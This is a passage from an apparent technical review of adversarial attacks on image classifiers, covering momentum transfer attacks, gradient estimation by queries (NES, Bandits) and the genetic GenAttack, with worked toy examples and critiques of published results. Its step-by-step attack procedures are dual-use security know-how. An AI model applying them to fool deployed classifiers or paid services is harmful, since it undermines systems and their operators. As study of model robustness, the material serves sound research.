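l(x) = w₁·l₁(x) + w₂·l₂(x) + … + w_K·l_K(x)

The weights are usually equal and add up to 1. The attacker computes the loss from the fused logits and runs MI-FGSM as before. In the toy example, fusing two surrogates whose last terms have opposite signs cancels those terms, so the attacker leaves the third pixel unchanged. This doesn't fool the target, but it avoids pushing the target in the wrong direction.

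Dong and colleagues held out each of the four ordinary networks in turn and attacked the other three. When Inception v3 was held out, MI-FGSM on the fused logits of the other three fooled it 87.9% of the time. Averaging the surrogates' probabilities instead gave 83.3%, and averaging their losses gave 81.9%. Fusing logits fooled the other held-out networks 69.6% to 81.2% of the time.

Momentum and extra surrogates raised I-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 by similar amounts. With the best single surrogate, the rate was 37.8%. Adding momentum raised it to 69.8%, and using three surrogates without momentum raised it to 72.1%. When Dong and colleagues combined the two, most of the benefit of each remained.

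The combination won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers supplied 5,000 images, set perturbation budgets between 4 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, and ran every attack against every submitted defence. The winning untargeted entry attacked eight networks at once, so its win is evidence for momentum and surrogate ensembles together.

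Targeted transfer was much harder. With six surrogates, 20 steps and a budget of 48, three times the usual size, MI-FGSM produced the chosen class on a held-out ordinary network in 11.4% to 17.6% of attempts. I-FGSM did so in 3.3% to 9.0%. The surrogates classified the images as the chosen class almost every time.

### Why does momentum help?

Dong and colleagues propose that each network has small regions around an image where it makes errors that other networks don't. I-FGSM follows the gradient into such a region, while momentum carries the search past it. They compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogates as training data and the target as test data. If that is right, optimising harder against the surrogate should do little to improve transfer.

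In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) attacked ResNet-34 with a budget of 8/255 and tried the images on Inception v3. I-FGSM had a success rate of 20.6%. Auto-PGD and AutoAttack, which are much stronger tests of a defended model, reached only 20.8% and 20.7%, while MI-FGSM reached 36.8%. In this experiment, the qualities that make an attack strong on a known model did not help it transfer.

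Dong and colleagues also give more direct evidence that momentum steadies the search. The cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is close to 1 when they point the same way, was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. They add that steadier directions give the total perturbation a larger L2 norm, and the attack may transfer better simply because the perturbation is larger.

These two explanations are hard to separate. Every sign step has the same L2 length, so the length of the total change depends on how well the steps line up. In the table above, momentum takes the pixel to the limit of the budget, while I-FGSM leaves it halfway. A shrinking norm could also explain why I-FGSM transfers less well as the number of steps grows. A single step uses the whole budget on almost every pixel, but more steps bring more reversals, which leave pixels short of the limit.

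Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) tested the norm explanation in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*. They measured the root mean square error (RMSE) of each perturbation, which is its L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. With an L-infinity budget of 16, which also limits the RMSE to 16, the RMSE was about 7 for PGD and about 12 for PGD with momentum. They then ran seven optimisers on four surrogates and measured the average error rate of nine other networks. When they stopped every attack at an RMSE of 15, almost all the optimisers transferred equally well. When they instead stopped the attacks at the same loss on the surrogate, plain gradient descent changed the images more than momentum did and transferred better.

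That is strong evidence that size explains much of momentum's advantage over I-FGSM. But an RMSE of 15 is an extreme setting, since almost every pixel has to be near its limit, and it may hide differences that matter in ordinary attacks.

Other studies disagree about whether transfer depends on the L2 norm. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on cloud services, found that transfer was closely related to the L2 norm and not to the L-infinity norm, and that raising the L2 norm at a fixed L-infinity norm of 0.1 could increase transfer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) reports little correlation between transfer and the L2 norm. But it also describes the norms as relatively similar across attacks on the same surrogate, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity barely varies.

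The direction of the change must matter as well as its size, and the best argument for this comes from FGSM. It moves nearly every pixel to the limit, so its L2 norm is about as large as the budget allows, yet in Dong and colleagues' experiments it fooled Inception v4 only 28.2% of the time, against 48.8% for MI-FGSM. They also ran versions of the attacks under an L2 budget, which the one-step attack uses in full by design and the momentum attack can't exceed. On Inception v4, the one-step attack succeeded 41.0% of the time, the iterated attack 39.9% and the momentum attack 67.6%.

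Comparing how visible the changes are is another way to check whether momentum helps only by enlarging them. If it did, I-FGSM with a bigger budget would do equally well. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates. Stronger transfer attacks make more visible changes at a fixed budget, but at equal success they score better on almost all measures of image quality because they can succeed with a smaller budget. The main success rate includes the surrogate as well as seven targets, so it doesn't measure transfer alone.

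Dai and colleagues also added a penalty on the largest pixel change to MI-FGSM. The penalty made the changes 31% less noticeable according to LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, while the success rate stayed competitive. Apparently, some of the pixels that MI-FGSM changes by the maximum allowed amount don't need to change that much.

Perturbation size probably explains much of the gap between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, but MI-FGSM's advantage over FGSM must come from better directions.

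### Later methods

Most later transfer attacks keep the running sum and change the gradient that goes into it.

NI-FGSM uses Nesterov momentum. The attacker computes the gradient at the point where the existing sum of past gradients would carry the image, and can therefore correct the search direction slightly earlier.

The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. This is the same idea as data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of each picture so that it doesn't memorise details.

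Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) samples points around the current image and corrects the gradient by adding the difference between the average gradient in that neighbourhood and the gradient at the image itself. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a form in which the corrected gradient is the neighbourhood average.

Wang and colleagues reran more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, with 1,000 ImageNet-type images, a budget of 16/255 and 10 steps for untargeted attacks. The targets included convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and vision transformers, which cut it into patches and learn how the patches relate. For images made on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, some of the success rates were:

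| Attack | VGG-16 (convolutional) | Inception v3 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5% | 38.9% | 15.4% | 29.7% |
| DIM | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
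| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

MEF searches for flat regions, where the loss stays high even if the image changes slightly. OPS averages over many image transformations and random perturbations. Both are far stronger than MI-FGSM, which researchers now use mainly as a baseline and as a component of other attacks. On the two convolutional targets, MI-FGSM was only a few points ahead of FGSM, a much narrower lead than in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

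Averaging over altered images or nearby points has brought larger gains than better optimisation alone, which fits the overfitting explanation. Tao and colleagues replaced the sign function in MI-FGSM with a separate scale for each pixel, based on past running sums. They proved that their attack, unlike one with fixed sign steps, always converges when the loss has a simple shape with no false peaks. Its success rate on Inception v3 was 38.4%, against 36.8% for MI-FGSM. Variance tuning raised the rate to 48.4% in the same set-up.

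Averaging requires extra computation. Tao and colleagues timed I-FGSM at 20.7 seconds and MI-FGSM at 20.9, so momentum adds almost no time. NCS, a recent attack that reached 62.8% on Inception v3, took 288 seconds for the same number of steps. Comparisons at equal step counts therefore favor the newer methods, although an attacker who sends no queries may have plenty of time.

Some published improvements may also be partly due to weak baselines. Wang and colleagues found that several newer gradient-based attacks failed to beat VMI-FGSM. One of them, AI-FGTM, averaged 36.3% over their 13 networks and defences, below MI-FGSM's 38.3%.

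Targeted transfer has improved too. In 2023, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* found targeted success rates close to zero for most models and attacks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, L2T, an attack that learns a combination of image transformations at each step, made Inception v3 predict the chosen class 79.4% of the time and ViT 41.5%. It used the usual budget of 16/255 and a single ResNet-50 surrogate, but ran for 300 steps.

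### Crossing between architectures

In the table above, every attack crafted on ResNet-50 fools ViT less often than Swin. Adding surrogates helps, even if they are all convolutional. Wang and colleagues ran a basic ensemble attack on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 together. It fooled ViT 32.2% of the time and Swin 65.3% of the time, more than double the rates MI-FGSM achieved using ResNet-50 alone.

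In the other direction, they used attacks designed for transformers. Token gradient regularisation, which damps extreme gradient values inside the transformer, made images on ViT that fooled VGG-16 80.3% of the time, ResNet-50 57.9%, and PiT, another transformer, 61.3%. So a shared architecture family doesn't guarantee better transfer, and some targets, such as VGG-16, seem easy to fool with images made on almost any model. These figures don't show that transfer from transformers is easier in general, because the two directions used different attacks.

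### How much depends on shared training data?

Nearly all of these success rates come from favourable conditions, where the surrogate and the target learned to sort ImageNet photographs into the same classes. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of that overlap. Suya and colleagues warn that success can drop significantly without similar data. This warning applies to all the figures above, though the size of the drop is unclear.

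Training both models on the same data isn't enough to make an attack transfer, either. On CIFAR-10, PGD attacks computed on an undefended copy of Mądry and colleagues' network transferred poorly to the defended version, though both had learned from the same images.

A few methods relax the requirement. CDTP, one of the attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, trains a generator network to produce the changes. The generator can learn from paintings or cartoons and still produce changes that work on ImageNet photographs. In the benchmark, CDTP fooled Inception v3 95.9% of the time but ViT only 38.3%. CDTP also needs feedback from a pre-trained network, so its results don't show what an attacker could do if every available model had learned from unrelated pictures.

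DSVA trains its generator against two surrogate networks that learned visual features without class labels. It fooled Inception v3 89.3% of the time and ViT 56.3%, which suggests that a surrogate doesn't need to be trained on the target's class labels.

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can also train one to imitate the target by submitting images to the target and learning from its outputs. Dong and colleagues considered this impractical for ImageNet-scale models because it takes an enormous number of queries. Training a surrogate this way also loses the main advantage of a transfer attack, which is needing no queries.

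## Bandits: estimating the gradient from output scores

An attacker who can query the target can use the returned scores to estimate its input gradient and then take PGD steps along the estimate, without training a surrogate model to imitate the target. Ilyas and colleagues note that a surrogate becomes more attractive if the attacker wants to alter many images, because they need to train it only once.

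### One pixel at a time

The simplest way to measure a slope from outputs alone is a finite difference. The attacker queries the image, moves it a short distance h in some direction v, queries it again and divides the change in loss by the distance:

slope along v ≈ (L(x + h·v) − L(x)) / h

For small h, this is the dot product of the input gradient with v. A smaller h gives a more accurate slope in principle, but if h is too small, rounding and noise hide the difference between the two losses. Attackers therefore tune h by experiment.

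If v changes only one pixel value, the slope is one entry of the gradient. Measuring the whole gradient this way takes one query per pixel value plus one for the unmodified image, or 268,204 queries for Inception v3. At the commercial price of $2.40 per thousand predictions mentioned earlier, one gradient costs about $640, and PGD needs a new one at every step.

ZOO (zeroth order optimization), which Pin-Yu Chen and four co-authors published in 2017, avoids estimating full gradients by using coordinate descent. The attacker measures the slope for one pixel value, changes that value, and moves on to another. This works well on the toy classifier, whose output is m = 0.8 − 5·d1 + 2·d2 + 40·d2·d3. Using two queries per pixel, the attacker finds that m falls as the first pixel rises, so they raise it to 0.10, then lower the second pixel to −0.10. The third pixel now has a slope of −4, so they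 raise it as well, and m drops to −0.3 after six queries.

Real images have far more pixels. ZOO further reduces the number of queries through methods such as searching over a smaller version of the image and concentrating on the pixels that seem to matter most. Even so, attacking an ImageNet classifier with it takes hundreds of thousands of queries, according to Ilyas and colleagues.

Measuring pixels in groups takes fewer queries than measuring them one at a time. *Practical Black-box Attacks on DNNs using Efficient Querying* describes two ways to do this. The attacker can group pixels at random and measure one slope per group, or measure slopes along principal components, which are the directions in which a set of images varies most. Single-step untargeted attacks using these methods succeeded close to 90% of the time with 200 to 800 queries per image. Iterated attacks needed around 8,000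 queries and succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

### Random directions

NES, the older method that Bandits competes with, moves all the pixels at once. The attacker draws several random directions u, measures the slope along each one from both sides, and averages:

estimate = average of [ (L(x + h·u) − L(x − h·u)) / 2h ] · u

Each direction u assigns every pixel value an independent random number from a normal distribution. If the loss rises along u, the attacker adds some of u to the gradient estimate, and if it falls, they subtract some. Each term contains a small part of the true gradient and a lot of noise. Averaging the terms partly cancels the noise but preserves the gradient.

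Ilyas and colleagues gave NES 100 queries per gradient estimate under an L-infinity budget and 10 under an L2 budget. The gradient consists of 268,203 unknown slopes, so 100 random directions capture on average only 100/268,203 of its squared length. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about 0.02, which means the two are almost at right angles.

### How accurate must the estimate be?

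Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate the gradient must be for an attack to work. They kept the correct gradient signs for a random 20% of the pixel values and replaced the rest with random signs. A single FGSM step using these signs, with a budget of 0.05, made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

About 60% of the signs in this experiment were correct, because half of the random ones are right by chance. The effects of the right and wrong random signs cancel on average, so the step should raise the loss by only about a fifth as much as a full FGSM step if the loss is roughly linear. The random sample probably included images that the classifier already got wrong, in which case the 60% success rate somewhat overstates the attack's effect.

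A fifth of the full effect is still much more than one NES estimate gives. The estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the true gradient, so a sign step using it achieves roughly 2% of the FGSM gain. NES therefore has to take many steps, each with a new estimate.

Ilyas and colleagues define the gradient estimation problem as finding, with a fixed number of queries, a unit vector whose expected dot product with the true gradient is as large as possible. This dot product approximates how fast the loss rises when the attacker moves the image along the estimate, so an estimate can be useful even if it is wrong about most individual pixels.

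### Why NES looked close to optimal

Each measured slope gives the attacker one linear equation, which sets the dot product of a known direction and the unknown gradient equal to that slope. With 100 equations and 268,203 unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements. The standard choice is the shortest of these, called the minimum-norm least-squares solution.

If the rows of a matrix A are the directions and y is the list of slopes, the two estimates are:

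NES: Aᵀy

Least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

The extra matrix in the second formula corrects for overlaps between the directions and for differences in their lengths. Random directions in a very large space hardly overlap, so the correction is small. In 268,203 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.002. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the difference between the two estimates' dot products with the true gradient shrinks towards zero as the number of queries becomes small relative to the number of pixel values.

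Statisticians already knew that least squares is optimal for this kind of problem. When measurements are few, it has the lowest variance of all estimators that fit them exactly. NES gives nearly the same answer as least squares, so NES seemed to leave little room for improvement.

The theorem's numerical bound is weaker than Ilyas and colleagues suggest. For an image with 300,000 pixel values and 100 queries, they calculate that the two dot products differ by at most 5/4 of the gradient's squared length. But the difference can't exceed the squared length anyway, because the least-squares dot product is never larger than that and the NES one is never negative. So the bound adds nothing at the query count they used for L-infinity attacks. At 10 queries, the bound is half the squared length, which is a real but very loose restriction. The lack of overlap between random directions is a better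 reason to believe the two methods are equivalent in practice.

The optimality result also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient except the measured slopes. If some gradients are more likely than others, an estimator that favours the likely ones can do better with the same queries. For example, an attacker who knows that two pixels always have equal slopes needs only one measurement for both. Such knowledge is called a prior.

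Ilyas and colleagues found no significant sparsity in the gradients of 5,000 images on Inception v3, whether they described each gradient by pixels, by wavelets (small wave patterns at different scales) or by principal components. Sparsity, where a few entries hold most of the gradient, would have been a convenient prior because an attacker could then have used compressive sensing, a family of methods that recover sparse signals from few measurements.

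### Two regularities that do exist

Successive gradients in an attack are similar. Ilyas and colleagues ran NES on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the true gradients at consecutive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The gradients remained correlated even when a single step had an L2 length of 4.0, which is about as long as a whole L2 budget. The gradient estimate from one step is therefore a good starting point for the next. Ilyas and colleagues call this the time prior, and Bandits-T is the version of Bandits that uses only this prior.

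Neighbouring pixels also have similar slopes, much as they tend to have similar colours. To measure this, Ilyas and colleagues divided the true gradients of 5,000 images into square tiles and replaced each slope with its tile's average, treating each colour separately. Even with large tiles, the tiled gradient still pointed in much the same direction as the original. Bandits-TD uses this similarity between neighbouring slopes, called the data prior, together with the time prior.

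Tiles make the estimation problem much smaller. *Prior Convictions: Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Bandits and Priors* uses tiles 6 pixels on each side, which reduce Inception v3's 268,203 slopes to about 7,500 averages. A hundred random directions in 7,500 dimensions give an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.12 to the tiled gradient, six times the figure without tiles. Some of that gain is lost because the tiled gradient only approximates the true one.

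### The algorithm

Bandit optimisation is a branch of learning theory named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In each round, a player chooses an action and learns only that action's reward. In this attack, the action is a guess at the gradient, and the reward is the dot product of the guess and the true gradient. The attacker measures this dot product by finite differences. The theory allows the reward for an action to change between rounds, which suits the attack because the gradient changes as the attacker alters the image.

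The attacker carries a vector v, the current guess, which starts at zero. In the L2 version, each round has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction u with a length of about 1, and form two probes on opposite sides of the current guess, v + c·u and v − c·u. The constant c sets how far the probes are from the guess.
2. Query the loss at x + h·(v + c·u) and at x + h·(v − c·u), where x is the current image. Call the results L₁ and L₂.
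3. Compute Δ = [(L₁ − L₂) / 2ch] · u.
4. Update the guess: v ← v + λΔ, where λ is the update rate.
5. Move the image a fixed distance along v, then project it back into the allowed set as in PGD.

The attack ends when the predicted label changes or the queries run out. With the data prior, v and u contain one number per tile and colour, and the attacker enlarges them to full size before adding them to the image. (*Prior Convictions* divides by ch instead of 2ch in step 3, which just doubles the effective update rate.)

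Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker moves the image along the sign of v and uses a different update in step 4, called exponentiated gradients. It keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1:

p = (v + 1) / 2

p ← p·exp(λΔ) / [ p·exp(λΔ) + (1 − p)·exp(−λΔ) ]

v ← 2p − 1

p acts like the probability that a slope is positive. An entry of v that starts at 0 has p = 0.5. If λΔ is 0.5 for that entry, p rises to 0.73 and v to 0.46. A second estimate of the same size raises v only to 0.76, because each further estimate in the same direction has less effect.

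After any number of rounds, each entry of v equals the hyperbolic tangent of λ times the sum of its estimates. The hyperbolic tangent maps every number into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign, so given the same estimates, the exponentiated update moves the image exactly as simple addition would. The two updates can move the image differently only because v also affects where the attacker places the next probes.

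### A sign error in the published formula

The formula for Δ above has the opposite sign from the one in *Prior Convictions*. The paper defines the player's loss as the negative dot product of the guess and the gradient, so a good guess has a low loss. Its printed estimate works out as (L₂ − L₁)u, which points towards a lower classifier loss, and its printed update adds this estimate to v. Following these formulas literally would make the true class more probable.

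This is almost certainly an error in the write-up, not the experiments, because an attack that lowered the loss could not have reached the reported success rates. Royal Bank of Canada's AdverTorch implementation, BanditAttack, computes L₁ − L₂ and adds the result, and a comment in its code describes the image step as gradient ascent on the loss.

The code also differs from the paper's experiments in other ways that affect the attack's strength. Its default update rate is 0.1 for both norms, while Ilyas and colleagues used 0.1 for L2 but 100 for L-infinity. Its default probes are also extremely small. Each moves the image by an L2 length of 0.01, or an average of about 0.00002 per pixel value for Inception v3. Ordinary image files store colours in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the altered image in such a file would erase nearly all of the change. An attacker whose target accepts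 only these files would need much larger probes.

### Four queries on the toy classifier

For the toy classifier, we define the loss as −m, so the attacker wants to raise it. We keep the image fixed, treat the loss as linear around it, and set the update rate to 1. The true gradient is (5, −2, 0), but the attacker can't see it.

| Pair of queries | Direction u | Measured slope | Carried vector v | Corner given by the signs of v | m at that corner |
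|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, −1) | 3 | (3, 3, −3) | (0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1) | 7 | (10, −4, 4) | (0.10, −0.10, 0.10) | −0.3 |

For the first direction, the slope is 5 − 2 − 0 = 3, so the attacker adds 3 × (1, 1, −1) to v. The second pixel now has the wrong sign because the first pixel's larger slope outweighed the second's. For the second direction, the slope is 5 + 2 + 0 = 7, and adding 7 × (1, −1, 1) corrects the sign. A full step to the corner given by v then fools the classifier. The search used four queries, not counting a final one to check the label.

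The attacker was lucky with the third pixel. Its true slope at the start is zero, so the 4 in the carried vector is noise from the random directions. If the second direction had been (1, −1, −1), the slope would still have been 7, but v would have been (10, −4, −10). At the corner with those signs, m is 0.5 and the attack fails. In a real run, the attacker moves the image a little after each pair of queries. Once the second pixel has decreased, the third has a nonzero slope that later probes can detect.

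### The carried vector and momentum

The carried vector v resembles the running sum in MI-FGSM, especially if the loss is linear. Both probes contain v, so in the linear case its contribution cancels when the attacker subtracts one loss from the other. Each round then adds the slope along u, multiplied by u, and v is the sum of all the estimates so far. This is momentum with a decay factor of 1, but without MI-FGSM's rescaling of each gradient.

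NES uses nearly the same sum but restarts it from zero after each image step. In the toy example, where the image doesn't move, NES with the same two directions would give (5, −2, 2), half of the carried vector. The methods differ only when the image moves. NES then makes 100 new queries, while Bandits keeps its earlier measurements and makes two. With a limit of 10,000 queries, an L-infinity attack can therefore take 100 image steps with NES and 5,000 with Bandits.

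However, the two running sums solve different problems. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes exact gradients, but on a different model from the target. Bandits estimates the target's own gradient, but each two-query measurement gives the slope in only one direction, so a single estimate is almost useless alone. Bandits therefore depends on accumulation far more than MI-FGSM does.

BanditAttack also rescales both probes to length 1 before each query, which matches the paper's definition of the payoff. The attacker therefore measures only how well the direction of the guess agrees with the gradient, and lengthening v without changing its direction has no effect. Updates add only the part of the gradient that v does not already point along, and they get smaller as v gets longer. If the image did not change, v would settle in the gradient's direction instead of growing without limit.

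When the gradient changes, old measurements can mislead the attacker until enough new ones outweigh them. The cosine similarity of 0.9 suggests that a measurement is still useful after one step, but Bandits may carry it through hundreds of steps. If the changes at each step were unrelated, the similarity would fall to about 0.35 after ten steps. The success of Bandits in experiments suggests that the gradient stays more stable than this, or that new measurements arrive quickly enough to correct the estimate.

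### Results on ImageNet

Ilyas and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 random ImageNet images, with at most 10,000 queries per image. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the budget was 0.05 for L-infinity and 5 for L2. They tuned the settings of all three methods by grid search, which makes the comparison with NES fairer than one against default settings. The results on Inception v3 were:

| Budget | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, successful attacks | Mean queries, images NES solved |
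|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| L-infinity | Bandits-T | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| L-infinity | Bandits-TD | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| L2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| L2 | Bandits-T | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| L2 | Bandits-TD | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

Bandits-TD was clearly better than NES under both budgets, although the gap is exaggerated in the paper's text. According to the text, the attack was six times less likely to fail in L-infinity and three times less likely in L2, but the ratios in the table are 4.8 and 2.2. For L2 queries on the images that NES solved, the reduction is fivefold in the text and 2.9-fold in the table. The table is probably more accurate, since *blackbox bandits*, the code repository by Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry (2018), lists the same figures. The ranges in the paper's abstract, two to four times fewer queries and two to five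 times fewer failures, also fit the table better.

How much each prior helped depended on the norm. In L-infinity, the time prior almost halved the failure rate, and tiles more than halved it again. In L2, the time prior reduced the failure rate by only 4 percentage points, while tiles cut it by about half. The time prior may have helped less in L2 because NES used only 10 queries per estimate there. NES was already updating the image fairly often, so it had less to gain from reusing old measurements.

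All three methods failed more often under the L2 budget, but that budget was also much tighter. It allowed changes of length up to 5, about a fifth of the longest change the L-infinity budget allowed.

The advantage was less consistent on two other networks, which Ilyas and colleagues attacked with the settings that they had tuned on Inception v3:

| Network | NES failures, L-infinity | Bandits-TD failures, L-infinity | NES failures, L2 | Bandits-TD failures, L2 |
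|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.4% | 3.4% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| VGG16 | 10.5% | 8.4% | 11.6% | 17.2% |

On VGG16 in L2, Bandits-TD failed about one and a half times as often as NES, contradicting the paper's claim that its best method consistently outperforms NES on these networks. Its successful attacks still used fewer queries, averaging 594 against 1,244 for NES. Bandits has more settings to tune than NES, including the probe size, the update rate and the tile size, so its performance may drop more when an attacker can't tune it to the target. Tuning on an unfamiliar service would take queries that these averages don't include.

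The last column of the Inception v3 results may also understate how many queries Bandits-TD saves on images that both methods solved, because its averages may include failed attacks. The appendix's VGG16 results suggest this. In L2, Bandits-TD has a mean of 1,219 queries on the images that NES solved, about twice its mean over all successful attacks. Given the two failure rates, these figures can't both be averages over successes alone. The larger one probably includes failed attacks, counted at or near the limit of 10,000 queries.

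### What later estimators improved

Under an L-infinity budget, a PGD step uses only the signs of the gradient, so measuring the sizes of the slopes may waste queries. SignHunter, from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), searches for the signs directly. The attacker starts with a guess for every sign, flips a large block of them, keeps the flip if the loss rises, and repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks. An image with n pixel values has 2ⁿ possible combinations of signs, but the number of queries this search needs grows only in proportion to n. With that many queries, SignHunter is guaranteed to do at least as well as FGSM, which uses the true gradient.

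For Inception v3, a number of queries proportional to n could mean hundreds of thousands, as with finite differences, so the guarantee is little use to an attacker limited to 10,000. The practical case for SignHunter comes from experiments, in which it outperformed FGSM and the best earlier black-box attacks with a fraction of that number. It is also easier to use because, as O'Reilly and Al-Dujaili point out in *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks*, it needs neither hyperparameter tuning nor a reduced search space such as tiles. Each query also builds on the result of the previous one, whereas NES draws new random directions at every step.

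Other researchers looked for better priors. An attacker who has a surrogate model can use its gradient as a first guess and correct it by querying the target. This combines transfer with score-based access, and the surrogate's errors do less damage because the attacker can detect them from the target's scores. The attacker has to decide how far to trust the surrogate, since following a poor prior uses queries less efficiently than trying random directions.

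In *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) reported that estimators combining priors with finite differences had shown promising experimental results, but that whether and how fast such methods converge was little understood. They set out to analyse this. The optimality argument in *Prior Convictions* doesn't answer the question because it concerns the quality of one estimate at one image, while an attack depends on a long series of estimates at changing images.

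Many more methods have appeared since then. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a shared code base and benchmark for black-box attacks, implements 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks. Some of the query-based attacks, including Square Attack, don't estimate a gradient.

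## GenAttack: evolving altered images without a gradient

GenAttack also works without a gradient estimate. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method based on natural selection. The attacker keeps a small population of altered images and queries the target on each one to score its fitness, which is how close it comes to the chosen wrong class. The attacker then builds the next generation mostly from the fittest images. Crossover combines two images into a new one, and mutation changes an image at random.

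Alzantot and colleagues designed GenAttack for an attacker who can see the probabilities of all classes but not the logits. The attack is targeted, so the attacker picks a wrong class t before starting.

### One generation

The attacker makes N copies of the original image and adds a separate random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value of every copy. Each generation then has six steps:

1. Query the target on the images in the population and compute their fitness.
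2. Stop if the target labels the fittest image as t. Otherwise, copy that image, called the elite, unchanged into the next generation.
3. Convert the fitness values into selection probabilities with a softmax, and use them to draw two parents for each of the other N − 1 places.
4. Build each child by taking every pixel value from one parent or the other at random.
5. Mutate the child: with probability ρ, add to each pixel value a random number between −αε and αε.
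6. Clip the child so that it stays within the budget.

The fitness of an image is

log p_t − log(sum of the other probabilities)

where p_t is the probability of the chosen class. Alzantot and colleagues write that they could have used p_t alone, but found it more efficient to reward a fall in the other probabilities as well. However, the probabilities add up to one, so the others fall by exactly as much as p_t rises, and both versions rank the images in the same order. The improvement must come from the logarithm, which changes how strongly the attacker favours the better images.

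Early in an attack, this makes a large difference. An image's probability of being selected as a parent is proportional to exp(fitness/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose one image gives the chosen class a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.002. With a temperature of 0.3, the default in the code that Alzantot and colleagues released, the attacker is about ten times as likely to pick the second image as the first. If fitness were p_t, the attacker would pick the second only 0.3% more often.

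Huawei's (2019) reimplementation of GenAttack in MindArmour, its toolbox for testing models, lacks this advantage. Its fitness is the plain difference between p_t and the sum of the other probabilities, so parents are drawn almost evenly until the chosen class becomes fairly likely. The code also does not clip the perturbation to the budget after the first generation, so a reported success may have exceeded the budget. Results from this version can therefore make GenAttack look weaker or stronger than it is.

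### Two parents that fail and a child that succeeds

The toy classifier has only two classes, so the fitness is exactly −m. Take two altered images, A with changes (0.08, −0.06, 0.02) and B with changes (0.02, −0.09, 0.09). Crossover can combine them in eight ways, two of which just copy a parent:

| Pixel 1 from | Pixel 2 from | Pixel 3 from | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 0.232 |
| B | B | B | 0.196 |
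| A | B | B | −0.104 |
| A | A | B | 0.064 |
| A | B | A | 0.148 |
| B | A | B | 0.364 |
| B | B | A | 0.448 |
| B | A | A | 0.532 |

Both parents fail, but the child (0.08, −0.09, 0.09) fools the classifier. It takes the large change to the first pixel from A and the useful combination of the other two from B. Mutation would have had trouble fixing B, because with α at 0.4 it moves a pixel by at most 0.04, and B's first pixel has to rise by more than 0.039 if the others stay the same.

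Crossover spreads out the children's values of m, so some children are much better than either parent and selection can keep them. It doesn't improve the average child. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the children's mean m is 0.235, slightly worse than the parents' 0.214.

### An error in the printed crossover formula

In step 4, Alzantot and colleagues want the child to inherit more from the fitter parent. Their paper gives the probability of taking a pixel value from the first parent as

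p = fitness₁ / (fitness₁ + fitness₂)

In the toy example, A has a fitness of −0.232 and B has −0.196. The formula gives A a selection probability of 0.232/0.428, or 0.54, although A is the worse parent.

This happens in every generation. An image has positive fitness only if p_t is above 0.5, but then t is already the top class and the attack is over. While the attack is running, every fitness value is therefore negative or zero, and dividing one negative value by the sum of two gives the worse image the larger share.

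The released code doesn't have this problem because it uses the parents' selection probabilities, which are always positive. Under the code's rule, at a temperature of 0.3, B supplies each pixel value with a probability of 0.53. The chance of producing the successful child is 13% with the code's rule and 11% with the printed formula, so the error hardly matters in the toy example. It matters far more for the two images with target probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, where the better parent supplies 91% of the child's pixel values under the code's rule and 47% under the printed formula. The published results presumably come from the code's rule, but anyone who reimplements the attack from the paper will get a weaker version.

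### Saving queries

Each generation of N images requires N − 1 queries, because the attacker already knows the elite's score. A larger population explores more in each generation but requires more queries. Alzantot and colleagues tried several sizes on 20 images and chose six as a compromise.

A rough calculation shows why small populations do well. If the loss is nearly linear over the range of one mutation, the fitness changes of many mutated copies of an image form a bell curve around zero. On average, the best of five copies is 1.16 standard deviations above zero, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above. A generation with ten times as many queries therefore makes less than twice as much progress.

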